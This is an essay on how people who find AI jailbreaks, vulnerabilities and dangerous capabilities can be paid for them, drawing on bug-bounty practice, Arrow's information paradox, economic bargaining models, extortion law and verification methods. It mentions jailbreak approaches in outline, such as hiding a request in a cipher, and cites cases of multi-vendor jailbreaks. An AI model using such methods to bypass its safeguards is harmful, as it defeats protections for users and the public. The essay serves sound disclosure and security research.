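# Paying for reports of AI vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities

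## What is being sold, and why payment is uncertain

People outside AI companies sometimes discover things about AI systems that those companies, and others, would pay to know. A user may find a way round a chatbot's safeguards, or a scientist may gather evidence that a model can help someone do serious harm. Such information is called a finding. Software companies have long bought findings through bounty programmes, which are standing offers to pay for reports that meet stated rules, and several AI developers now run their own. OpenAI will pay up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional security flaw (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Most finders cannot expect nearly that much, and many cannot be sure of being paid at all.

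### From discovery to payment

A researcher might have a universal jailbreak for a commercial chatbot. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. The other party is the developer, the company that makes the model and could fix the weakness if it knew the method.

The researcher has already spent time, perhaps weeks of failed attempts, with no promise of payment. The work may also have broken the developer's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that probing a model for harmful answers violates usage policies, and that a safe harbour (a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow its testing rules) may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers themselves, so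 they have experience of the problem and also an interest in how it is resolved.

The researcher then writes a report with the input, the model version and the model's answers, and sends it to the developer. Disclosure here means telling a buyer or developer the content of a finding, and publication means telling everyone. It can be hard to find out where to send a report. As of August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

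The developer's staff then check the report, which security teams call triage. They try to reproduce the result, ask whether it falls within the programme's scope (the kinds of finding it accepts), look for an earlier report of the same thing, and grade how serious it is. A second report of a known finding is a duplicate and usually earns nothing. This stage is risky for the researcher because the company that grades the finding also pays for it. The researcher and the developer may also disagree about whether the finding is real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed a jailbreak of a new Anthropic model within days of its launch, and Anthropic's denial that it was a real one. Ordinary software programmes also reject most submissions. The security company Sophos reports in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* 1,343 paid vulnerabilities out of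 7,091 submissions since 2017, or about 19%, although a careful researcher with a real finding presumably does better than the average submitter.

If the report passes triage, the developer works on a fix and pays the researcher at around this stage. The researcher will have handed over everything of value long before then.

### What a finder may hold

A jailbreak is only one kind of finding. A typical jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to give weapon-making instructions it otherwise refuses to give. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its developer meant to prevent, such as a fault in a chat service that shows one customer another's conversations. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, such as a script that collects those conversations.

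A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can materially help someone cause serious harm, whether or not its safeguards work. One example would be a controlled trial in which untrained people do markedly better at a hazardous laboratory task with the model's help than with a search engine. Such a finding differs from a jailbreak, and the difference affects the price. Jailbreaking a weak model may expose nothing worth guarding, and a strong model may have a dangerous capability even if nobody has bypassed its safeguards yet.

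Terminology varies, and payment can depend on which term applies to a finding. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting system, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prefer "flaw" as the broadest term and keep "incident" for events that have already caused harm or broken a policy. Some companies do not count a jailbreak as a vulnerability. OpenAI's public programme for AI abuse and safety risks excludes jailbreaks (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026), but the company invites selected researchers to private campaigns for certain types.

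### Arrow's disclosure problem

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the underlying difficulty in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He wrote that a buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Economists have since modeled this disclosure problem formally, but Arrow's plain statement is enough to show how it applies to the researcher.

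Before someone reports a universal jailbreak, the developer has only a stranger's word that it exists, and anyone can make that claim. After the report, the developer has the input itself and can start on a fix the same day. The transaction itself gives the developer no reason at either point to pay what the finding is worth. That reason has to come from a contract, a published rule, or a wish to receive more reports later.

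Barton-Cooper's experience comes close to the pure case. In October 2025 he emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, with screenshots of what the model had produced. The company's bounty programme excluded problems with the model and directed people to the email address he used. By his account, he received only an automated reply. He could not tell whether the company had used the report or whether anyone had read it, and he had nothing left to bargain with because he had already disclosed the jailbreak.

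Arrow noted that sellers can avoid this problem if they keep property rights in the use of the information. The buyer can then inspect it before paying, because inspection gives no right to use it. Patents work roughly this way. A jailbreak seldom comes with any comparable right, and the developer uses the information simply to stop the jailbreak from working. Arrow also worried that any one purchaser could copy the information at little cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. A developer that fixes the vulnerability also destroys most of the value of the researcher's own copy, at least for that product.

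Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect information before paying may rely on the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose half of all universal jailbreaks are worth $10,000 to a developer and half are worth $70,000. A developer that cannot tell them apart in advance will offer no more than $40,000. Someone who accepts $40,000 for a $70,000 jailbreak gets $30,000 less than it is worth to the developer, and will refuse if someone else offers $50,000. A flat posted reward, such as the $50,000 that OpenAI (2026) offers for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, is somewhat similar because it pays the same amount whatever the finding is worth. The developer can instead promise to grade each finding after seeing it and pay accordingly, but then the researcher has to trust the grader.

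Arrow saw some benefit in the difficulty of owning information. Once information exists, and if passing it on costs nothing, society does best when everyone has it free, but then nobody has much reason to produce it. The case for giving everyone free access needs amending for jailbreaks, because every affected developer should have the method at once but criminals should never have it. Giving it to everyone is therefore no substitute for paying the finder.

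### Who might buy

The developer is the obvious customer, but several other parties may want the same finding, for different ends.

- A developer wants to fix the weakness, and to learn of it before customers, journalists or regulators do.
- A broker buys findings in order to resell them or pass them on, and earns its keep by knowing buyers whom the finder does not. Some third parties already collect reports about any company's systems; Longpre and colleagues include Mozilla's 0DIN among them.
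- Governments want to understand what AI systems can do and to get them secured. The UK's AI Security Institute gives those two purposes for its own work in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. An intelligence agency may have a third, which is to use a vulnerability against someone else. Official interest does not always bring money: the UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs a vulnerability research initiative that, The Stack notes, pays no reward for disclosure.
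- A security firm can use a finding to test its clients' products, to build tools that detect attacks, or to advertise its own skill.
- Criminals want to use the jailbreak, or to sell access to it, for as long as it works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Russian cybercriminals who have already employed jailbreaks.

The developer pays to stop the jailbreak from working, while the criminal needs it to keep working, so a sale to either one spoils what the other would have bought. An honest researcher will not sell to a criminal at any price, which may leave only one realistic buyer. The researcher's outside option (what they get if no deal is made) is then to publish for credit or stay silent.

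The developer may not want the finding either. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a 2023 workshop report, warned that organisations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their AI systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add a legal motive, since a written record of a known risk could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Neither source shows how often these motives determine a developer's response, and an unanswered email could equally mean that the safety team is understaffed.

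### How AI findings differ from software bugs

Arrow's problem applies to ordinary software flaws as well, and the security industry has found workable ways to manage it. Those arrangements work less well for AI findings, first because the findings are harder to verify. A conventional program given the same input in the same state normally does the same thing. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which surveys AI vendors, quotes a Meta policy that excludes findings that "cannot consistently be reproduced". For attacks that hijack an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf), OpenAI's public safety programme requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time.

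Under such rules, a working jailbreak can fail review by chance. Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in five, each attempt independent of the others. An attacker who tries ten times has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but a reviewer who tries once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. If the reviewer makes ten attempts and requires at least five successes, even an attack that works half the time will fall short about 38% of the time. The reviewer may also test the wrong version or product. Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know the model, its version and the product through which the finder reached it, while most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

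AI vulnerabilities are also harder to fix cleanly. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts software flaws, which developers often fix with small changes to code, with well-known AI vulnerabilities that have no known fix. The difference is one of degree. The paper itself cites Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers consider unpatchable in general, and some AI flaws can be fixed quickly. When US government testers built an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The fixes may have been quick because the attack relied partly on conventional security flaws.

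In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to jailbreak Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, they reportedly told Anthropic first; Amazon's chief executive is also said to have discussed the matter with US officials. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 from all users for more than two weeks. A new filter now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also rejects harmless programming requests more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof.

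Partial fixes complicate payment because, by custom in software, the developer pays and the finder may publish once a flaw is patched. If no fix is ever complete, the developer can delay both indefinitely. Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its programme partly because fully mitigating them is infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute its related claim that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort, since some defences can block a whole class of them after being given a few examples. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested that a bounty might reward information even where no fix exists, because accurate documentation of a system's limits is useful to the people who rely on it.

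One jailbreak may work on several companies' models. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that relays vulnerability reports to affected companies, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. One of the two worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with almost the same wording. The centre recorded a statement from DeepSeek but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X, although it noted that various vendors had altered their services. Such a jailbreak is hard to sell to all eight companies because the finder has to approach each one separately, each gains if another pays and the fix spreads, and a confidentiality agreement with the first may forbid talking to the second.

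A developer cannot patch a dangerous capability the way it patches a bug in code. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base model. Anthropic put stronger safeguards around one and restricted the other to approved organisations, but the underlying ability remained in both. A developer that receives a dangerous-capability finding can add filters, limit access, retrain the model or delay its release. Each of these costs money or loses customers, which makes developers reluctant to buy the finding. The finding is also unusually hard to sell without giving it away, because a researcher who says which harmful task the model can help with has already told the developer what to test.

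The value of such evidence depends on what other systems can do. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks, as SecurityBrief UK describes it, reserves a severe rating for techniques that give attackers something they could not readily get elsewhere, or that save them significant skill, time or resources. Anthropic argued on similar grounds that the Amazon finding was minor, since other public models could identify the same software flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is fair. A finding can therefore lose value during negotiations because another AI company releases a better model.

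Finders still get paid despite these problems. They can bargain before or after revealing what they know, prove that a finding works without revealing the method, or submit the finding to a bounty programme that has already published its rules and rewards. Some rely on a buyer's concern for its reputation or sell through a broker. Those with evidence that a model is dangerous may have to find someone other than its developer to pay them.

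## Bargaining before and after disclosure

Arrow's problem is easiest to see when a finder and a developer deal with each other once, with no published rules and nobody else interested. Suppose a finding is worth $50,000 to the developer, and writing the report would take $1,000 of the finder's time. Any price between those two figures would leave both better off.

If the finder discloses first, the developer already has the full $50,000 benefit when it decides what to pay. Each dollar it pays reduces its gain, so a developer that cares only about this deal pays nothing. A finder who foresees this stays silent, because reporting would cost $1,000 and bring in nothing. The flaw stays open, and the two forgo a joint gain of $49,000. Someone who expects this outcome may never look for flaws at all. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party has to commit something it cannot recover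 before the price is settled, and the other party can take advantage of that.

A developer that pays before disclosure takes the risk that the finder has nothing to hand over. If a real finding is worth $50,000 and only one in twenty strangers who claim to have one really does, the developer should pay each of them no more than $2,500. But anyone can collect $2,500 by lying, and as more people do so, the share of real findings falls, so the developer should pay even less. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) argues that when sellers with nothing to offer can enter freely, contracts signed before any disclosure bring in very little for a seller who has no money to put at risk.

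Their own models describe two ways for the seller to get paid. In one, the seller reveals everything and relies on being able to reveal it again to someone else. In the other, the seller reveals part and sells the rest.

### Revealing everything to one of two competitors

Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, consider an inventor with little money whose invention is easy to copy and not protected by any property right. Two competing firms could use it. The invention is either valuable or worthless, only the inventor knows which, and any demonstration would let a firm copy it. Anton and Yao found that, contrary to the usual advice, a poor inventor can reveal the whole invention to one firm before signing a contract, negotiate afterwards, and still expect a sizable share of its market value.

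Suppose there are two firms. A firm that has the invention to itself earns 100, but if both have it, each earns 30. Once the first firm has seen the invention, it could refuse to pay and hope to keep the 100. But the inventor still knows how the invention works and can take it to the second firm, which would gain 30 from it and so would pay up to 30. The first firm's profit would then fall from 100 to 30. It can prevent this by paying the inventor about 30, which leaves it with about 70.

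If the first firm paid 30 in cash with no conditions, the inventor could keep the money and sell to the second firm as well. The first firm can prevent this by promising to pay 30 only if it remains the sole user of the invention. Selling to the second firm would then cost the inventor 30, which is the most the second firm can offer, so the two have nothing to gain from a deal. In their later account of the model, Anton and Yao put the necessary payment at approximately the duopoly profit, which is what each firm earns when both have the invention. If the first firm offers less, the inventor and the second firm can write a contract that benefits them both but would not attract an inventor with a worthless invention.

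Anton and Yao call this the blackmail model. The threat to go to the competitor is believable even if the inventor is not vindictive, because the inventor would profit from carrying it out. A cheated inventor might also go to the competitor out of spite, but spite would not explain what happens when the first firm offers a small payment instead of none.

For the same reason, the threat disappears if the second firm would earn nothing from the invention. Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, note this for markets where competition between two successful firms drives both their profits to zero. With a duopoly profit of 0 instead of 30, the second firm would pay nothing for the invention, so the inventor can't threaten the first firm and is back in the bare case. The threat is also easier to neutralise when the seller has savings, because a contract can require the seller to forfeit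 some of them if the invention spreads.

### Revealing a part and selling the rest

In their 2002 model, Anton and Yao measure how much the seller knows by θ, the chance of success that its knowledge would give a firm trying to develop a new product. Two firms are trying, and each has a chance α of succeeding with what it already knows. A firm that succeeds alone earns a prize Π. If both succeed, competition leaves them with nothing. The seller also has a limited amount of money, L, that it can lose under a contract, and this serves as its bond.

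The sale then goes as follows.

1. The seller learns θ, which nobody else knows.
2. The seller discloses know-how worth r, which cannot exceed θ. Both firms see it and may use it free of charge.
3. Each firm offers a contract with two payments: one if that firm turns out to be the only success, and another if it earns nothing. The second payment may be negative, in which case the seller pays the firm, up to the amount of the bond.
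4. The seller accepts one contract and gives that firm the remaining know-how.
5. The firms succeed or fail, and the parties settle up.

The free sample gives both firms some know-how and lets them infer how much more the seller probably has. They then bid against each other until the price of the remaining know-how reaches (θ − r)Π. Each firm bids that high partly because the know-how would improve its own chances, and partly because losing the auction means facing a stronger competitor.

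Take a prize of $100,000, firms that each have a 20% chance of success on their own, and a seller whose know-how would raise that to 60%. The seller's bond is $10,000. The equilibrium disclosure in Anton and Yao's model is

r = L/Π + (1 − L/(αΠ))θ,

which here comes to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.4. The seller gives away enough to raise each firm's chance from 20% to 40%, and sells what would take one of them from 40% to 60%. That remainder fetches an expected $20,000. Under the contract, the seller receives about $73,300 if the buyer is the only firm to succeed and loses the $10,000 bond otherwise. The buyer has a 36% chance of being the only success (0.6 × 0.6), so these amounts average out at $20,000.

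Buyers can trust the sample because a seller earns nothing extra by bluffing. A weaker seller with know-how worth only 0.4 could disclose all of it and pretend to have 0.6. This seller would get the same contract, but the buyer would have only a 24% chance of being the only one to succeed. The seller's expected payment would be about $17,600 and the expected loss on the bond $7,600, for a net $10,000. If the same seller disclosed honestly, they would reveal 0.3, sell the remaining 0.1 and also earn $10,000.

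A smaller bond can make bluffing more profitable than honesty. If the bond falls to $5,000 and the stronger seller still discloses 0.4, firms that believe the seller has another 0.2 will still bid an expected $20,000 for it, but the penalty for failure will be smaller. The bluffer would then earn about $11,700, compared with $5,000 for being honest. The firms know this, so they would stop believing that a seller who discloses 0.4 has 0.6. To convince them, the stronger seller has to disclose 0.5, which leaves only 0.1 to sell. The table shows the results for several bond sizes when the seller's know-how is worth 0.6.

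| Seller's bond | Know-how given away | Seller's expected payoff | Share of the value that the know-how adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.20 (nothing the firms lacked) | $40,000 | 100% |
| $10,000 | 0.40 | $20,000 | 50% |
| $5,000 | 0.50 | $10,000 | 25% |
| $1,000 | 0.58 | $2,000 | 5% |
| Close to zero | Close to 0.60 | Close to zero | Close to 0% |

The payoff in the third column equals L(θ − α)/α, which does not depend on the size of the prize. If the prize doubles to $200,000 and the bond stays at $10,000, the seller has to give away 0.5 instead of 0.4 and still earns $20,000. A larger prize makes bluffing more tempting, so an honest seller has to reveal more, and in this model the extra disclosure cancels the whole gain. The result depends on buyers' suspicion that some sellers have nothing. If everyone knew that every seller had at least something useful, a seller without a bond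 would still earn a positive amount.

Anton and Yao note that an inventor who spends everything on developing an idea will have no money left to post as a bond when selling it, and so might do better to sell earlier or find a financial backer first. A seller with very little money may also prefer to reveal everything, as in the 1994 model. Anton and Yao left it to later work to combine the two approaches and determine which is better.

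### When no competitor would pay

The 1994 model requires a second buyer who would gain from the information, and most AI vulnerabilities have no such buyer. If a flaw in one company's chat service shows customers each other's conversations, only that company can fix it, and a rival has no use for the fix. A rival might like to embarrass the company, but buying an attack on a competitor's product would be legally risky and would look terrible if it became public. With the earlier numbers, the second firm's gain is 0 instead of 30, so the first firm is free to offer nothing, as the developer did in the $50,000 example.

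A jailbreak that works on several companies' models, such as the one the CERT Coordination Center found to affect eight services, looks more promising. It has several possible buyers, since each company would want to protect its own model. But the first company does not lose 70 when the second one learns of the jailbreak. It may lose nothing, and it may even benefit, since a scandal at one AI company can bring stricter regulation for all of them. It therefore has little reason to pay for exclusivity. This is probably fortunate, because exclusivity would leave other companies' users exposed. The finder may still be able to sell the same report to each company separately, but that is a different strategy with its own difficulties.

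Some findings do fit the model. A researcher who finds a cheap way to train filters that stop a whole class of jailbreaks has know-how that would give one developer an advantage over another. The researcher could reveal it to one company and still have something to offer the next. But such a finding is closer to an invention than to a bug report, and most finders do not have one.

The 2002 model depends less on a second buyer. In a version with only one buyer, Anton and Yao find that a seller who discloses something and then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer earns the same L(θ − α)/α as before. A finder facing a sole developer can therefore still be paid if the finder can dictate the terms, but a lone researcher writing to a large AI company rarely can. Anton and Yao also study a case where the seller approaches one firm privately and that firm makes the offer. The seller still gets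 paid, but only because it could otherwise disclose to both firms and let them bid. A finder with one possible customer does not have that alternative.

### Threats to publish and the law of extortion

A finder with no competitor to turn to could still threaten to publish the finding or sell it to attackers. In theory, this threat takes the place of the competitor in the 1994 model. If criminals would pay $20,000 for a jailbreak whose misuse would cost the developer $50,000, the developer should be willing to pay the finder a little over $20,000 to keep it from them.

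The threat is weaker in practice than in this calculation. An honest finder would not carry it out, and a developer that knows this can ignore it. A dishonest finder might carry it out, but the developer cannot be sure that someone who takes money for silence will not sell a copy anyway. A developer that has seen a jailbreak can also sometimes fix the model within days, after which publication does little harm. The first firm in the 1994 model had no such defence, because it could not make the inventor forget the invention. The threat lasts longest for flaws that the developer cannot fully fix, which are also the flaws that would do most damage if published.

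Making such a threat can be a crime. US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 875(d)) prohibits interstate messages that threaten to injure a person's or company's property or reputation with intent to extort money. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on hacking, also prohibits demanding money by threatening to damage a computer or to reveal information taken from one without authorisation. In England and Wales, section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 makes it blackmail to demand money "with menaces" unless the person making the demand believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it.

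A threat to publish can be wrongful even if the finder is free to publish the same information without asking for anything. In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), a case about a woman who threatened to sell a damaging story about a celebrity, a federal appeals court held that a threat to someone's reputation is wrongful if the person making it has no claim of right to the money demanded and could not reasonably believe otherwise. A finder who has earned a reward under a programme's published rules arguably has such a claim, but one who has no contract and writes "pay me $50,000 or I post this on Friday" probably does not.

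The best-documented case in bug bounties involves Uber. In 2016 Brandon Glover and Vasile Mereacre used stolen login details to copy data on about 57 million Uber passengers and drivers, then demanded a six-figure sum. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bounty programme and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Paying the money as a bounty did not protect either side from prosecution. Both men pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiracy to commit extortion involving computers, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and concealing a felony. The case is extreme because the two men had taken personal data and the company hid the theft. A researcher who has only a jailbreak, obtained through an ordinary account, is in a much better position, but it is unclear how a court would treat a demand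 for money from that researcher.

Security researchers commonly avoid the problem by telling the company about the flaw and saying that they will publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days, whether or not it pays. The deadline gives the company a good reason to fix the flaw quickly but no reason to pay. A threat to publish can raise the price only if the finder would drop it in return for payment, and that condition exposes the finder to a charge of extortion. A finder who obeys the law can therefore make little use of the 1994 model.

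### Disclosing part of a jailbreak

The 2002 model requires no such threats, but the seller must be able to divide the knowledge. Each piece must be useful by itself and indicate how much the seller is holding back. A single jailbreak prompt is hard to divide. If the finder reveals half of the text, the developer may learn nothing or may be able to guess the rest. Even a general description of the method, such as that it hides the harmful request inside a cipher, could let the developer's testers reconstruct a working prompt in an afternoon. A single jailbreak is more like the invention in the 1994 model, which either works or does not, and Anton and Yao point out that such an invention cannot be partly disclosed.

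A finder with ten working jailbreaks can do better by sending the developer two and offering to sell the other eight. The two would show the finder's skill, and the developer could reasonably infer that there were more. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. If the ten are variations on one idea, two may be all the developer needs. The finder would therefore have to give away examples that teach the developer little about the rest, which requires several different kinds of jailbreak, and few individual researchers have those.

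But finders can often say what a finding does without revealing how it works. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, argues that this is true of most information and that economists have overemphasized the exceptions. On this view, a buyer's offer depends on how useful the information would be, how likely the seller is to have it, and how likely the seller is to deliver it after being paid. A developer who is told "I have a universal jailbreak of your newest model's biological safeguards" can judge fairly well how useful the finding would be. If the jailbreak is worth $50,000 to the developer, and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the finder has it and will deliver it, the claim alone is worth $15,000.

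This is a fair correction to Arrow, and it explains why a developer may listen to a researcher with a good record but not to a stranger. It helps less when the developer cannot tell good sellers from bad ones. Leppälä accepts that some business ideas and screenplays cannot be described without giving them away. The same can be true of evidence of a dangerous capability.

The bond is a further difficulty because finders are often individuals with little money, which puts them in the bottom rows of the table. Some have already spent weeks on unpaid work. A partial remedy comes from Anton and Yao, who consider a seller with two pieces of knowledge, only one of which is legally protected. The seller always earns more by selling the protected piece first and using the proceeds as a bond for the second than by selling the two together. A finder with two findings might do something similar if a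 bounty programme's published rules cover only one of them. The reward for the covered finding would provide money to risk on the other. It would also show the developer that this person can find real flaws, although Anton and Yao's model does not include that benefit.

### What a third party can verify

In both models the firm pays according to its market profit, which outsiders can observe. Anton and Yao chose this because they thought a contract about the knowledge itself would be unenforceable. A court cannot easily tell how much knowledge a seller transferred, or whether the buyer got it from the seller, especially if the buyer could plausibly have developed it on its own. AI developers employ people to look for jailbreaks, so a developer's claim that it already knew about one will often be true and will always be plausible. Describing the knowledge in a contract may also give some of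 it away.

Payment for most security findings can't be based on market profit, because the benefit of fixing a flaw is an attack that never happens, and accountants can't measure that benefit. The parties need to tie payment to some other event.

Contracts for AI findings can often define success by its result and leave out the method, which is harder to do for the inventions Anton and Yao consider. A developer might agree to pay a finder $25,000 if the finder's input gets a named version of the model to answer at least eight of ten harmful questions from a sealed list, with an independent laboratory running the test. The contract doesn't reveal the jailbreak, and once the finder has signed it, a developer that refuses to pay after a successful test is provably in breach. Anton and Yao observe that if payment can depend on the knowledge that changes hands, the parties have in effect created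 a private property right.

In the $50,000 example, such a contract would leave the finder with $24,000 after the cost of writing the report, though still without compensation for the search. If the laboratory charges the developer $2,000, the developer comes out $23,000 ahead. People with no finding gain nothing by signing, because they will fail the test. The developer can ask for a refundable deposit of $2,000 to cover the laboratory's fee if the test fails. This deposit is a bond, but it only has to cover the cost of a failed test, however valuable the finding may be, so a poor finder could probably afford it or borrow it.

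The contract's value to the finder depends on how the payment condition is worded. "We will pay when we ship a fix" lets the developer avoid payment by delaying the fix. "We will pay if the report is new to us" depends on internal records that the finder cannot check unless the developer has lodged a dated copy with someone else. If payment depends on severity, the two sides can again dispute who should grade it. A test threshold is more reliable, but it rewards only what the test measures and has to allow for variation in the model's answers between attempts. The finder could also receive nothing for a jailbreak that gets seven answers out of ten if the threshold is higher, even though the jailbreak has some value.

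The developer must also agree to terms before it sees the finding, and it may not want to. Venture capitalists and Hollywood producers routinely refuse to sign confidentiality agreements with people who bring them ideas, and an AI company has similar reasons to be wary of contracts with strangers whose findings may duplicate its own. Even a signed confidentiality agreement would not be enough, because it limits whom the developer may tell but does not usually oblige it to pay. A developer can avoid negotiating with each stranger by publishing one offer to everybody in advance. A developer that expects to deal with the same finders again may pay even without a contract.

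If the parties sign a contract that includes an independent test, the testing laboratory has to run the jailbreak, so it gets a copy. The finder then has to trust the laboratory instead of the developer, unless there is a way to run the test without showing the jailbreak to anyone.

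## Proving a finding without handing it over

Several techniques let a finder prove something about a finding without first giving it to the buyer. The simplest is to post one line of text online, which is free but proves very little. The most elaborate is to run the whole negotiation inside hardware that neither side can inspect.

### Hashes and careful descriptions

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file or make a different file that matches it. Someone who finds a jailbreak on 1 March can post its hash that day and reveal the text in June. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the finder had the text by 1 March. Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, suggested posting a hash as protection against a buyer who rejects an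 exploit and then claims to have discovered it. He had tried to sell two exploits and posted a hash for one of them.

A hash reveals nothing about the contents of a long or unusual file. But if the jailbreak follows a common template, a developer could hash thousands of likely versions and look for a match, so the finder should add random characters to the file before hashing it. The developer learns from the hash only that the finder has some file, not whether it contains a real finding. Miller noted that a hash brings in no money and does not stop a buyer who has seen the exploit from using it.

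Hashes could do more to settle disputes about duplicates. If a developer posted dated hashes of the jailbreaks its staff already knew, it could later prove that it had one before a finder reported it, without asking the finder to trust its internal records. But changing one word of a jailbreak changes the whole hash, so someone would still have to read both texts to decide whether they use the same trick.

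The finder can also describe what the finding does, as Leppälä suggested, but Miller showed that even a short description may be enough for the buyer to find the flaw independently. Suppose a seller has a flaw in WU-FTPD, a file-transfer program, and says that it requires no login and works reliably because it is a stack overflow (a kind of memory error). The buyer can then look for that kind of error in the small amount of code that runs before login. If a seller says that a flaw affects every version after 3.21a, the buyer can compare that version with the next one to see what changed. Buyers also need these details to set a price, so a seller who withholds them will get a lower offer.

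Developers of AI models could use such hints in the same way. If a researcher tells a developer that an attack works on its new model but not on the last one, the developer's staff can focus on what changed between the two. They know what those changes are and can run thousands of automated attacks against them overnight.

### Supervised demonstrations

A demonstration is more convincing than a description, but a seller who owns the computer used for it could have altered the machine, and a buyer who owns it could secretly record the attack. Miller proposed dividing control of the computer between them.

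1. The buyer and seller meet in person.
2. The buyer brings discs with the operating system and any applications needed.
3. The seller brings the exploit and the hardware.
4. The buyer installs and updates the software while the seller watches.
5. The seller connects to the machine by cable and runs the exploit.
6. The seller takes the hardware home.

The buyer sees the exploit work on a clean, current copy of the software, and the seller takes away the only machine that could have recorded it. Miller admitted the method is slow and expensive, and that a seller with very advanced hardware implants could still cheat. Travel and a day's work for two people might be worthwhile for a $50,000 exploit but not for a $500 one.

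The same procedure could work for an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. The buyer would bring the weights and a list of harmful questions, and the seller would bring the computer and the jailbreak. The buyer should first ask the questions without the jailbreak, in case the model answers them anyway.

The seller could also cheat in a way that Miller did not have to consider, by writing the harmful answers into the secret text and telling the model to repeat them. To rule this out, the seller can give the buyer a hash of the text before seeing the questions. The test software then checks that the seller uses the same text for every question.

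### Escrow with a tester

If the two sides cannot meet, the developer can deposit the money and the finder can deposit the jailbreak with a trusted tester. If the jailbreak passes an agreed test, the tester sends each side what the other deposited. If it fails, the tester returns the money and deletes the jailbreak. Miller wrote in 2007 that no such general third party existed for exploits.

Until the developer pays for the details, it learns only whether the jailbreak passed. The finder bears the risk that the tester will leak the jailbreak, sell it or get hacked, and a tester that holds dozens of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target. The tester may also favour the developer, since a large developer may bring it work every month while a finder may appear only once. A fee that does not depend on the result helps somewhat. The advantage for both sides is that a human tester can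 read the model's answers and tell useful instructions from nonsense that sounds convincing, which none of the cryptographic methods below can do.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of exploits

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an exploit, the statement might be "I know an input that makes this version of the program write outside its allotted memory." The developer would learn that such an input exists without seeing it, and no third party would need a copy.

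*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that produces such proofs for ordinary software. The tool translates a program into instructions for a simple imaginary computer, and then into a huge set of equations. The equations have a solution only if every step of a run follows correctly from the previous one and the run triggers the flaw. A finder who has the exploit can work out a solution. The finder's and developer's computers then exchange messages that prove the finder has a solution without disclosing it. Cuéllar and colleagues tested the tool on three real programs, whereas earlier systems had handled code snippets of up to 50 lines and small microprocessor puzzles.

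| Program | Flaw | Size (instructions) | Steps in the run | Running time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | Writes outside its memory | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | Writes outside its memory | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | Leaks other users' data | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

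These times come from a server with 128 processor cores and 2 TB of memory. A day and a half of computing is affordable for proving a serious flaw in a library that much of the internet uses. But the three flaws were already public and fixed, and Cuéllar and colleagues had to divide FFmpeg into parts by hand to make its proof efficient. Someone who finds a new flaw would need similar expertise, which may cost more than the computer time.

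The statement itself also reveals information about the flaw. For OpenSSL, the developer would learn the kind of flaw, a limit on the length of the run and the types of instruction involved, but not which function contained it. Miller's warning about descriptions applies here too, because a developer who knows for certain that some GIF file makes FFmpeg write outside its memory can search with more confidence than one who has only heard a rumour.

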